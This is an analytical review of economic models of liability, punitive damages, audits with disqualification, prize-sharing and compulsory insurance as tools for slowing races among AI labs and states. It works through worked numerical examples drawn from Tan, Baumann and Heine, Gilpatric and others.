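Baumann and Heine also consider a regulator that must approve the product before sale and is less likely to approve one developed in a hurry. If developing the product 1% faster lowers the chance of approval by 0.5%, the part of the multiplier above 1 is halved, so the multiplier in the example falls from 61 to 31. If it lowers the chance by 1%, compensatory damages are enough. Such an approval process can therefore replace punitive damages, but only if the regulator can tell hurried work from careful work.

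### Customers and bystanders

The victims in Baumann and Heine's model are the winner's customers. They can't see how fast a particular firm worked, but they guess the typical risk correctly and pay less for a product that might hurt them without full compensation. They also pay more when damages exceed the harm. With a multiplier of 61, customers as a group expect $10 billion of harm and $610 billion in damages, so they would pay $600 billion more for the product than if damages only compensated them.

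On average, the higher price fully offsets the punitive part of the winner's damages. The damages then slow a firm only because going faster than customers expect raises the damages it pays but not the price it gets. It is hard to believe that real buyers would pay extra for a product because they might win punitive damages in a lawsuit over it.

If the victims are bystanders, the price doesn't adjust and the damages come out of the winner's profit. Each extra dollar of expected damages makes winning worth a dollar less. It also makes staying in the race worth about 1/n of a dollar less, because each firm has a one-in-n chance of being the one that pays. The difference, (n − 1)/n, is a second brake on speed. Adding it to the derivation changes the formula to approximately

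m = 1 + (n − 1)/(ε + (n − 1)/n) × E/expected harm,

where E is now the profit each firm would expect if damages only compensated victims. This version is an extension of Baumann and Heine's model, and it ignores discounting during the race. The table applies both formulas to the three-firm example.

| Effect of speed on accidents (ε) | Multiplier if victims are customers | Multiplier if victims are bystanders |
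| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 121 | 52 |
| 1 | 61 | 37 |
| 2 | 31 | 24 |

The multiplier is lower in every row when the victims are bystanders. At ε = 1, the winner's expected liability is $370 billion, more than a third of a $1 trillion prize. The multiplier also depends less on ε when the victims are bystanders. When they are customers, damages can slow the race only through the link between speed and accidents, so damages must be enormous if that link is weak.

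Baumann and Heine suggest paying punitive damages to the public instead of to victims and their lawyers, so that nobody has an incentive to sue for the windfall. Customers would then have no reason to pay extra for the product in the hope of receiving those damages, so the bystander formula would apply to customers too.

Both kinds of victim are plausible for AI. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The businesses bear the cost of these mistakes, so the price they pay for access depends partly on how safe the model is. The company therefore gains from making the model safer even when it doesn't pay for the mistakes directly, but it may still invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the whole benefit.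 Tsoy gets similar results when the company itself is liable.

Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophes. Business customers may well price in such errors, but someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system may never have dealt with its developer. The bystander formula fits that case better, and also fits a disaster whose victims are mostly not customers.

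The multiplier leaves out any benefit that an early invention brings to other inventors. Baumann and Heine accept that such benefits would justify lower damages, though they note that empirical studies cast doubt on the importance of these benefits. Even the lower figures in the table far exceed the damages needed for compensation, and courts may also face legal limits on punitive awards.

### Taking away the prize

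A fine or an award of damages leaves the winner with the prize. In sport, the usual penalty for cheating is disqualification, and economists who study tournaments have explained why it can deter better than a fine. *Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs* (Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues, 2006) adapts a model by Gilpatric to managers who compete for promotion and can cheat by hiding pollution.

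Applied to labs, the model has N rivals, and an audit with probability η that uncovers every cheat. A lab that cheats when its rivals don't has a chance P of finishing first, instead of 1/N. If an audit catches it, it loses the prize and pays a fine F. With S for the gap between the winner's and the losers' payoffs, cheating is worth (1 − η)PS − ηF and honesty is worth S/N. The audit probability that removes the temptation to cheat is therefore

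η = (P − 1/N)/(P + F/S).

The fine's effect depends only on its size relative to S. Disqualification matters even without a fine, because the lab loses a chance P of winning the whole prize. In the earlier three-lab example, cutting safety raised a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 38.3%. The table shows how often a regulator would have to audit to deter that cut if the losers get nothing. All columns use the paper's formula, but the middle one omits the disqualification term.

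| Fine as a share of the prize | Audit probability needed, fine only | Audit probability needed, fine and disqualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No audit rate is enough | 13.0% |
| 1% | No audit rate is enough | 12.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 3.6% |

Disqualification alone deters cheating as much as a fine of 38.3% of the prize, and adding a 1% fine to it makes almost no difference. For AI, disqualification might mean barring a lab from deploying or selling its system. This would threaten even a lab that couldn't pay a fine, and unlike damages, it doesn't require an accident. However, the model assumes that an audit always uncovers cheating, and a cut in safety research may be much harder to prove than doping.

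How well forfeiture deters cheating also depends on what happens to the forfeited prize. Curry and Mongrain (2009), in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, argue that the prizes in a tournament determine both what a contestant gains by cheating and what it stands to lose. They find that giving a disqualified winner's prize to the best honest contestant reduces the monitoring needed to keep everyone honest, because honesty then brings an extra chance of winning. It also makes contestants less likely to cheat simply because they expect others to. Wu and Bayer, summarising the paper, note that a second prize also reduces the monitoring needed. In a race with no prize for second place, deterrence has to come entirely from the threat of losing the winner's prize.

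Disqualification is a weaker threat to a lab that is unlikely to win. Under Gilpatric's formula, if cheating adds five percentage points to a lab's chance of winning, deterring a leader with a 60% chance takes an audit probability of 7.7%, while deterring a laggard with a 10% chance takes 33%. Stowe's *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* reaches the same general conclusion with a model of two unequal contestants. An organiser can deter all cheating more cheaply by auditing the laggard more often than the leader. In some circumstances, though, the leader is more likely to cheat, because it fears the laggard will catch up by cheating.

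Curry and Mongrain, by contrast, recommend monitoring the winner more than the loser. This is compatible with Stowe's recommendation, which concerns who is ahead before the contest rather than who finishes first. A regulator could watch the trailing labs most closely during the race and then examine whichever lab wins.

Stowe also finds that when there are too few audits to stop cheating completely, auditing both contestants at the same time deters more cheating than auditing each separately at random. If both cheat and are audited separately, one may be disqualified while the other escapes and wins by default. With joint audits, only an honest contestant can win by default.

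Penalties on a company may not reach the people who make its decisions. Evans and colleagues point out that a firm may want to obey the rules while its managers break them to win promotion, leaving the firm with the liability. Wu and Bayer consider a case in which a contestant pays the whole fine while a manager who shares the prize and helped decide to cheat pays nothing. In theory, moving part of the fine to the manager reduces cheating if fines are high but can increase it if they are low, because the contestant then pays less of the fine. In their laboratory experiment, sharing the fine reduced cheating when fines were high but did not increase it when they were low.

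### Making rivals hurry

In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that even large damages do not solve every problem a race creates. He considers a lab that publishes details of its model and training methods. The details may help trailing labs catch up, and the leaders may respond by going faster and taking less care. If a leader's system then hurts someone, the victim can sue the leader, but Weil thinks holding the publishing lab liable for its part in the race would be neither appropriate nor feasible. He adds that winner-take-all races may distort markets in ways that go beyond harm to third parties.

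The extended Armstrong formula gives a rough estimate of this gap. Suppose enmity is full, the liability ratio is 0.1, and a publication cuts the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.1. The leader's safety level falls from 0.39 to 0.19, so the risk of disaster rises from 61% to 81%. The leader's expected damages rise by a third, while the lab that published the details owes nothing for the extra risk.

Baumann and Heine's multiplier slows every firm and so weakens the pressure on the others, which means it can reduce this problem without anyone having to trace which firm made another hurry. But a court would have to base the award on the profits that all the competitors expected, as well as on the harm to the victim. Weil's own proposal for punitive damages would not take those profits into account, since he bases the damages on the catastrophe that a near miss could have become.

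## Damages when the catastrophe would hit every lab

A catastrophe that would ruin every lab gives each lab a reason for caution, even if no court would award damages. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that a race can cancel out this reason and that a cost borne only by the winner can restore it. Tan, a finance researcher, posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the source of the deposit proposal described earlier.

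The model builds on real options theory, which values the right to postpone an investment that cannot be undone. The theory usually predicts that investors wait when uncertainty is high. In some models of patent races, all the rivals wait until the outlook is clearer. A firm whose investment fails in those models loses only what it spent, whereas a failed AGI could ruin everyone. Tan wants to explain why the United States and China are speeding up despite that danger. His players are states, but the same payoffs can apply to labs.

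### Why the shared cost cancels out

Two players can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. The first to deploy is the leader, the other becomes the follower, and the game ends. The prize V changes at random over time, and the safety level s rises with the time spent on safety research. The follower keeps a share f of the prize, which is zero in a winner-take-all race. If the system causes a catastrophe, each player loses C. (Tan writes π, S and D for s, f and C.) The expected payoffs are

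- leader: (1 − f)sV − (1 − s)C − I
- follower: fsV − (1 − s)C

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − s)C, is the same in both payoffs. It cancels when a player subtracts one payoff from the other to see whether leading is better, which leaves (1 − 2f)sV − I. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on the choice.

Suppose the investment is $0.1 trillion, the safety level is 0.9, a catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion, and the follower gets nothing. These numbers do not come from Tan's paper. If the prize is $0.5 trillion, the leader expects to lose $0.65 trillion and the follower expects to lose $1 trillion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but leading is $0.35 trillion better than following.

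### Three deployment thresholds

Tan derives three threshold values for the prize: where players start racing to deploy, where the leader breaks even, and where the two players together break even.

| Threshold | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | I / [(1 − 2f)s] | $0.11 trillion |
| Private break-even | [I + (1 − s)C] / [(1 − f)s] | $1.22 trillion |
| Social | [I + 2(1 − s)C] / s | $2.33 trillion |

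When damages are between $0.11 trillion and $1.22 trillion, a player deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region. The outcome resembles the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found above their critical number of firms. When damages are between $1.22 trillion and $2.33 trillion, the leader expects a profit, but the follower expects a larger loss.

A worse catastrophe widens the region. If C doubles to $20 trillion, private break-even rises to $2.33 trillion and the social threshold to $4.56 trillion, while the racing threshold stays at $0.11 trillion. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously, would not slow the race unless it led regulators to change the payoffs. He considers only a change in beliefs about C, but a disaster might also convince labs that their systems are less safe. This would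 make little difference in the example, because even at a safety level of 0.5, players start racing when the prize reaches $0.2 trillion, although the leader would need $10.2 trillion to break even.

None of the thresholds depends on how volatile the prize is, which is odd for a real-options model. Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves out the value of being able to deploy later. A lone developer with that option would usually wait until the prize was well above break-even, so the second and third thresholds are probably too low.

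The shared cost returns to the calculation if the players differ in safety, but it can then speed up the race. A player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's expects to prevent some catastrophes by deploying first. In a winner-take-all race, its threshold becomes

[I − C × (own safety level − rival's safety level)] / own safety level.

In the example, a safety advantage of one percentage point is worth $0.1 trillion, which covers the investment. The threshold falls to zero, so the player would deploy a system with no commercial value just to keep its rival from deploying first. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium and cites heads of AI companies who have defended racing by arguing that they would be more careful than others. A player that thinks its rival is one point safer has the opposite incentive, and its threshold rises to $0.22 trillion. The proof of Tan's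 third proposition has a sign error, but it does not affect this formula or the three thresholds, which follow directly from the payoffs.

### The double-liability rule

Now suppose that the leader must also pay L if its system causes a catastrophe. This lowers the leader's expected payoff by (1 − s)L and leaves the follower's unchanged, so it does not cancel out. With a follower's share of zero, the racing threshold becomes

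[I + (1 − s)L] / s.

Setting the racing threshold equal to the social threshold gives L = 2C, which Tan calls the double liability rule. In the example, this rule would make the leader liable for $20 trillion. A liability of $1 trillion raises the racing threshold only from $0.11 trillion to $0.22 trillion, which is less than a tenth of the social threshold.

The same formula gives the liability ratio needed to stop a particular deployment. If the prize is $1 trillion, the liability must exceed $8 trillion. With no investment cost, the required ratio would be s/(1 − s), or 9 at a safety level of 0.9. This matches the extended Armstrong model for two level labs, in which damages of nine times the prize produce a safety level of 0.9.

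Ordinary compensation would be C, the loss to the rival. That would be enough for a developer with no rival to fear, since it would also count its own loss of C. In a race, the developer's own loss cancels out, so damages have to replace it too, which doubles them to 2C. This reason for a damages multiplier above 1 is different from the two discussed earlier, the chance of escaping liability and the profits taken from rivals.

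The first version of the paper had a different rule, which aimed only to raise the racing threshold to private break-even. Its formula requires no liability when the follower's share is zero, which cannot be right, because the race is fiercest then. The paper's payoffs give a required liability of C instead. In the example, $10 trillion of liability would therefore close the suicide region, and another $10 trillion would raise the threshold to the social one.

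The factor of two also depends on who suffers the harm and who receives the money. Two changes to the model, neither of them Tan's, show this:

- If the leader paid the damages to its rival, waiting would become more attractive at the same time as leading became less so. Damages of C would then be enough.
- If people outside the race were also harmed, the liability would have to cover their losses as well. With three labs that would each lose $1 trillion and outsiders who would lose $17 trillion, the leader would have to owe $20 trillion, which is the whole cost of the catastrophe, including its own share.

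The second case is closer to a race between companies, whose own losses would be a small part of a global disaster.

Tan accepts that no company or state could post 2C as collateral if C is the cost of global ruin. He expects liability to work best against severe disasters that people survive, and describes his results as a direction for policy rather than a target. Smaller liabilities still narrow the suicide region, but in the example each extra $1 trillion raises the threshold by only $0.11 trillion.

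### Sharing the prize instead

Tan's other remedy is to guarantee the follower part of the prize. The racing threshold reaches the social threshold when the follower's share is

f = (1 − s)C / [I + 2(1 − s)C],

which is about 0.48 in the example. The loser would have to receive almost as much as the winner.

Sharing has a strong effect near this point because each dollar moved to the follower both lowers the payoff from leading and raises the payoff from waiting. A pledge to give the money to outsiders would only lower the payoff from leading, so the leader would have to give away about 95% of the prize to reach the social threshold.

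The table combines liability and sharing, using Tan's formulas and the numbers in the example.

| Follower's share | Racing threshold, no liability | Racing threshold, $1 trillion liability | Liability needed to reach the social threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0.11 trillion | $0.22 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 25% | $0.22 trillion | $0.44 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| 40% | $0.56 trillion | $1.11 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
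| 47.6% | $2.33 trillion | $4.67 trillion | 0 |

A guaranteed share of 25% has the same effect as $1 trillion of liability. A share of 40% cuts the liability needed by more than four-fifths, to $3.2 trillion, which is still a large sum.

The table also helps to judge Tan's assumption that the follower gets nothing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner would completely dominate the losers. They may well be right, but if the follower kept 10% of the prize, the racing threshold would rise only to $0.14 trillion. The follower's share would have to be far larger to make much difference.

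Too large a share for the follower gives each player a reason to let the other go first. If the prize is split equally, the follower gets as much as the leader without paying for the investment. Tan is willing to set the share too high because delay does limited harm, while the harm from global ruin may be unlimited. But the players could then keep waiting for each other even after the technology had become safe.

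### What triggers the payment

In Tan's equations, the leader pays only if its system turns out to be misaligned, which happens with probability 1 − s. In the text, however, Tan proposes that the leader forfeit its deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. He wants the penalty to apply before a catastrophe because nobody would be left to collect it after an existential one.

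A certain forfeit is a much stronger deterrent than one that depends on a catastrophe. An uncertified leader would face a racing threshold of (I + L)/s, so a $1 trillion forfeit would raise the threshold to $1.22 trillion instead of $0.22 trillion. Reaching the social threshold would take a forfeit of $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion. The proposal is therefore ten times as strong as in the equations at a safety level of 0.9, and would be a hundred times as strong at 0.99. These figures come from changing the trigger in Tan's payoff formula and do not appear in his paper.

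The stronger effect applies only to labs without a certificate. A certified lab would lose at most its deposit after a catastrophe, so its threshold in the example would be no higher than $0.22 trillion. If the certifier approved systems with a 10% chance of catastrophe, labs would keep racing to deploy them. The deposit works more like a fine for deploying without a licence than like damages, and the race's safety depends mostly on the certifier. A large enough prize also makes the fine worth paying, and Tan warns that a leader might see the lost deposit as a reasonable price for dominance.

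### When a rival might hold back

The shared cost cancels out because Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same risk. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first survives, so the cost of war stays in its calculation and deters it from striking.

A small extension of his model covers the cases in between. Suppose that if a lab holds back, its rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. The lab's threshold is then

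[I + (1 − s)L + (1 − q)(1 − s)C] / s.

If q is 1, this is Tan's result. If there is a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back, the threshold without liability is $0.22 trillion, so that chance deters as much as $1 trillion of liability would. The table compares the two extremes.

| Liability | Threshold if the rival would deploy anyway | Threshold if the rival would hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
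| 0 | $0.11 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0.22 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $1.22 trillion | $2.33 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $2.33 trillion | $3.44 trillion |

In every row, confidence that its rival would hold back has the same effect on a lab's decision as $10 trillion of liability. This confidence also changes the outcome in the suicide region, where a lab expects to lose by deploying. It would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, but it would still deploy if it expected the rival to deploy. The region therefore has two equilibria, one where both labs race and one where both hold back, and both labs prefer the second.

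*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes much the same argument. In its model, a mutual pause is stable if the probability of doom is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause is stable when the risk is above 10%. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold. Apart from the investment cost, this is the same condition as being below Tan's private break-even threshold.

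*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes both possibilities in a single game. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets A and the second gets B. They are equally likely to win if they choose the same pace, but a country at the baseline pace has only a probability x of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. The table gives one country's expected payoff for the illustrative values A = 12, B = 2 and x = 0.3.

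| | Rival at baseline, c = 1 | Rival accelerates, c = 1 | Rival at baseline, c = 3 | Rival accelerates, c = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Accelerate | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates improves its prospects by (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 2 in the table, but brings on the shared cost. If the cost is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 3, each country does best by matching its rival, so the game is a coordination game, and two countries that trust each other can both keep to the baseline pace.

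When the rival accelerates, both countries bear the shared cost whatever the first country does, so accelerating improves the first country's payoff by 2 whether that cost is high or low. Tan's point that the shared cost cancels out applies to this case. A high shared cost deters the first country only when the rival does not accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues do not include liability, but a charge on whoever accelerates would work in both cases. With a shared cost of 1, an expected liability slightly above 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and one above 2 makes the baseline pace the better choice whatever the rival does. With a shared cost of 3, mutual restraint is stable without liability, but ruling out a race still takes a liability above 2. If labs already fear a catastrophe, modest damages may therefore be enough to keep a mutual slowdown stable, but starting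 one when they distrust each other may take much larger damages.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that keep investing until AGI arrives. Restraint can then be stable even in the prisoner's dilemma if countries earn more at the baseline pace than at a faster one before AGI arrives. In the example with a shared cost of 1, they have to earn 0.11 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1 more if the chance is 50%, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be impossible if the faster developer also earns more before AGI arrives, as seems likely for companies selling each new model.

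In these games, trust comes from outside the model. Fudenberg and Koh explain in *Racing to Ruin* how it can arise between two firms that see each other stop. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of a disaster that wiped out those profits. If its rival had already stopped, the firm would stop too, because the risk outweighs the gain. Each firm knows this about the other, so it expects its rival to follow if it stops. Neither therefore continues past the point where the risk starts to outweigh the gain. The disaster would ruin both firms, as in Tan's model, but its cost does not cancel out because stopping changes what the rival does.

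If a firm thinks its rival will probably race whatever happens, this argument fails and the result is close to Tan's. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful result when the danger is very high. Fudenberg and Koh find that above their upper cutoff for the hazard, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium no matter how long firms can hide new models from each other. In their model a leader can lower the danger by slowing down, whereas in Tan's someone always deploys.

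Some heads of AI companies describe their position as a coordination problem. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September, Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Such statements commit a lab to little, so one that planned to keep racing could make them too.

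The number of rivals also matters, because a single lab that deploys can expose all the others to the risk of catastrophe. If a lab has four rivals and each has an independent 50% chance of holding back, all four will do so only 6% of the time. In the earlier example, that 6% chance raises the threshold without liability from $0.11 trillion to just $0.18 trillion. A race among several labs can therefore come close to Tan's case even when each lab is fairly likely to hold back.

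## Which labs a liability rule slows

Slowing one lab may only help another to win. Defenders of liability can argue that a single rule for all domestic developers sets a minimum level of safety, making every lab more careful without changing which one leads. Opponents can argue that the threat of damages slows careful, wealthy labs and lets reckless labs that have less to lose overtake them. Either outcome is possible, depending on how unequally the rule affects the labs.

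### One rule for every lab

Suppose that, in a Tullock lottery between two labs, the leader would gain 1,000 by winning and its rival 800, perhaps because the leader has more customers ready to buy. In equilibrium, the ratio of their efforts equals the ratio of their prizes, so the leader wins with probability 1,000/1,800, or 55.6%.

Expected liability comes off each lab's prize. The table compares four cases, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any cited paper.

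| Expected liability | Leader's net prize | Rival's net prize | Leader's chance | Combined effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 55.6% | 444 |
| 10% of each lab's prize | 900 | 720 | 55.6% | 400 |
| 100 for each lab | 900 | 700 | 56.3% | 394 |
| 100 for the leader only | 900 | 800 | 52.9% | 424 |

A proportional charge slows both labs and leaves their chances of winning unchanged. Liability has roughly this effect if harm and revenue both grow with the use of a system. An equal charge of 100 on each lab slightly favours the leader, because it takes a larger share of the rival's prize. A charge of 100 on the leader alone lowers its chance of winning by 2.6 percentage points. The charge would have to reach 200, a fifth of the leader's prize, to give the labs equal chances.

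Ordinary damages are unlikely to produce charges this large. With a 1% accident risk and damages equal to the prize, expected liability is only 1% of the prize. If only the leader faced that charge, its chance of winning would fall from 55.6% to 55.3%. Expected liability that is small relative to the prize does little to slow the race or change who wins.

A single rule for both labs can also favour the more careful one. Suppose damages are 1,000 and the accident risk is 1% for the leader's system and 10% for the rival's. Under strict liability the leader expects to pay 10 and the rival 100, which raises the leader's chance of winning to 58.6%. This result depends on the rival being able to pay the damages.

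### Labs that cannot pay

Shavell's judgment-proof problem arises when an injurer can't pay for all the harm it causes. If x is the cost of care and p(x) the probability of harm, an injurer whose reachable assets y are smaller than the harm h minimises x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. It therefore takes too little care, and the smaller its assets, the less care it takes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among young companies that sell AI legal advice, whose potential liability far exceeds their assets. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that large companies can have the problem too, but for them it matters only in a catastrophe.

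In Ramakrishnan's example, a lab with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns, calculated from his figures, add the cost of each regime to the damages the lab would expect to pay under strict liability.

| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Total if the lab could pay everything | Total with $5 billion of assets |
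| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

A lab that could pay all the damages it might owe would choose the comprehensive regime. The lab with $5 billion in assets chooses the basic one, and the comprehensive regime would be its cheapest option only if it had more than $37.5 billion.

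Beard (1990) complicated the theory by noticing that a court cannot take money an injurer has already spent on care, so care is effectively cheaper for an injurer that might go bankrupt. Trout, following Shavell, notes that this discount matters less when accidents are rare. In Ramakrishnan's example, the discount takes only about $100,000 off the $10 million cost of the basic regime.

The other refinement is that a bankrupt firm loses its future profits as well as its assets. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric (2017) in which firms care about surviving. If an accident is the main threat to a firm's survival, the firm may take even more care than one that could pay for all the damage. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes even less care than its lack of assets would suggest, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. For a lab that is short of cash and losing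 the race, poor profits are the greater threat.

In the lottery with accident risks of 1% and 10%, the reckless rival gains from the liability rule only if its assets are below 80, or 8% of the damages. With assets of exactly 80, its expected liability falls from 100 to 8, or 1% of its prize. The leader's expected liability is also 1% of its prize, so its chance of winning is 55.6%, the same as without liability. Even if the rival could pay nothing, the leader's chance would fall only to 55.3%.

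This calculation assumes that courts can't take the prize to pay damages. A start-up that wins a $1 trillion prize is no longer poor, unless the accident destroys the prize. Lack of assets is therefore a bigger problem for accidents that happen before anyone wins, and for disasters that ruin the winner.

### When the leader drops out

Unequal liability changes the labs' odds of winning gradually in the lottery, but it can change which lab wins in the extended Armstrong race. The results below come from that extension, not the original paper.

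Suppose there is full enmity between the labs and the leader has a capability lead of 0.1. Without liability, the leader wins at a safety level of 0.1. If both labs face a liability ratio r of 0.2, then at any safety level below r/(1 + r), or 0.167, winning is worse than losing, and the leader wins at 0.267.

Now suppose that only the leader has to pay:

1. The rival owes nothing after a disaster, so it will accept any safety level above zero in order to win. The leader can keep it from winning only by going down to 0.1.
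2. At that level, the leader expects 0.1 from success and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 in damages. It would lose 0.08 by winning, so it withdraws.
3. The leader would come back if it could win at a safety level above 0.167. To prevent this, the rival, which is 0.1 behind in capability, can't go above 0.067.

If only one lab faces damages, its rival wins with a safety level of 0.067, and the risk of disaster rises from 90% to 93%. Applying the same damages to both labs would have cut the risk to 73%.

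| Liability ratio | Winner's safety if both labs are liable | Winner's safety if only the leader is liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 (leader wins) | 0.10 (leader wins) |
| 0.05 | 0.15 (leader wins) | 0.10 (leader wins) |
| 0.12 | 0.21 (leader wins) | 0.01 (rival wins) |
| 0.2 | 0.27 (leader wins) | 0.07 (rival wins) |
| 0.25 | 0.30 (leader wins) | 0.10 (rival wins) |
| 1 | 0.60 (leader wins) | 0.40 (rival wins) |

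If only the leader is liable, a ratio below about 0.11 has no effect on safety, because the leader still finds winning worthwhile even though it keeps less of the gain. Just above 0.11, the leader withdraws and safety falls almost to zero, because the leader is still nearly willing to compete and the rival must choose very low safety to keep it out. Larger damages make the leader less willing to compete, so the rival can choose more safety without drawing it back in. Above a ratio of 0.25, the race is safer than it would be without liability, even though the lab that owes nothing wins.

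If only the rival is liable, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.267, the same as when both labs are liable. The leader's safety depends on how much safety the rival would give up to overtake it. The leader's own liability matters only if it is large enough to make the leader withdraw. Making only the leader liable therefore doesn't address the source of the danger, which is the rival's willingness to cut safety.

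Partial liability for the rival can be enough to keep the leader in the race. The leader stays ahead as long as the difference between the two labs' values of r/(1 + r) is no larger than its capability lead. If the leader's r is 0.2 and the rival can pay half as much, the difference is 0.076. The leader then wins at a safety level of 0.191, compared with 0.1 without liability.

### Fault, users and parent companies

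Labs with the same assets can still face very different liability. Under a negligence rule, for instance, only careless labs are liable. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives better incentives to a lab that can't pay for the damage it might cause. He imagines a lab with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the lab, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the company by persuading a jury that it had been careful. He adds that the company's lawyers could make this argument to its managers.

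Ramakrishnan's example with three safety regimes gives a more modest result. If courts required the advanced regime, the lab with $5 billion would comply, because complying would cost $50 million, less than the $60 million total for the basic regime. If courts required the comprehensive regime, the lab would stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. It would comply only if it had more than $30 billion in assets, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to give the lab a significant incentive to adopt both stronger regimes, but his numbers support this only for the advanced one, unless the lab also counts the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy.

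A lenient standard can make a race less safe. Suppose both labs in the extended Armstrong race face a liability ratio of 0.2, but courts excuse any winner with a safety level of at least 0.1. The rival can now lower its safety to 0.1 without risking damages, so the leader's safety falls from 0.267 to 0.2.

Some labs may also have to spend more than others to meet the same standard. Trout cites work by Spulber (1989) showing that when firms have different costs of care, a uniform standard gives them the wrong incentives and shifts business between them. A lab with a strong safety team might meet the standard cheaply, but a negligence rule gives it little reason to take more care than the standard requires.

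A lab with many users is likely to cause more accidents than an equally careful lab with few. If revenue grows at the same rate as accidents, liability is close to proportional to revenue and changes the labs' chances little. But if the prize goes to the first lab to reach a certain capability, a lab with a popular chatbot pays for accidents that a lab without products never has. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the host, Nathan Labenz, suggests to Weil that liability might therefore encourage labs to keep their best models for internal use. Weil says he can't rule this out. He would also hold labs liable for harm from internal use, such as when hackers steal a model, and might require labs to buy insurance before they release anything.

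A lab may pass some of its liability costs on to its business customers. In one case Tsoy analyzes, a company made liable for its model raises its access fees, and nobody's safety investment or profit changes. In other cases, liability makes safety spending more worthwhile but also reduces the profits that fund it, so safety can rise or fall. A lab will find it harder to raise its fees if its customers can switch to an exempt rival.

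The effect of a liability rule also depends on corporate structure. A court can reach all of a large company's assets if the company builds and releases a model itself, but limited liability normally protects the parent if a separate subsidiary does so. A well-funded lab can therefore be as hard to deter as a poor start-up when another company holds its money. Liability also gives companies a reason to build and release models through subsidiaries.

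### Making every lab able to pay

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when a lab lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes. A lab that could never pay for a catastrophe has no reason to insure against one voluntarily. If the law requires cover, the lab pays for its risk in advance through the premium, which can fall when the lab takes more care. In Ramakrishnan's example, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $2 billion under the basic regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one. The lab would save $1.8 billion on its premium by spending another $190 million on safety. This requires an insurer that can measure the risk and will cover all $200 billion.

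Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, does not expect premiums alone to correct a race for first place. A fair premium charges a lab for the damage it is expected to cause, but it does not remove the advantage of being first. He thinks insurers can set a minimum level of safety by refusing to cover labs that ignore certain practices, or by funding safety research themselves. An insurer has no stake in which of its customers wins, so it has less reason than a lab to neglect safety research that would help them all.

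An earlier paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes copying the rules for nuclear power. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, nobody else would be liable, and damages would be capped so that insurers could cover them. Trout argues that a cap reduces deterrence less than it seems to, because a company's solvency already limits what it can pay. A cap could even make a race safer if it made liability more equal between labs. In the extended Armstrong race, a ratio of 0.1 on both labs gives a safety level of 0.191, compared with 0.067 for a ratio of 0.2 on the leader alone.

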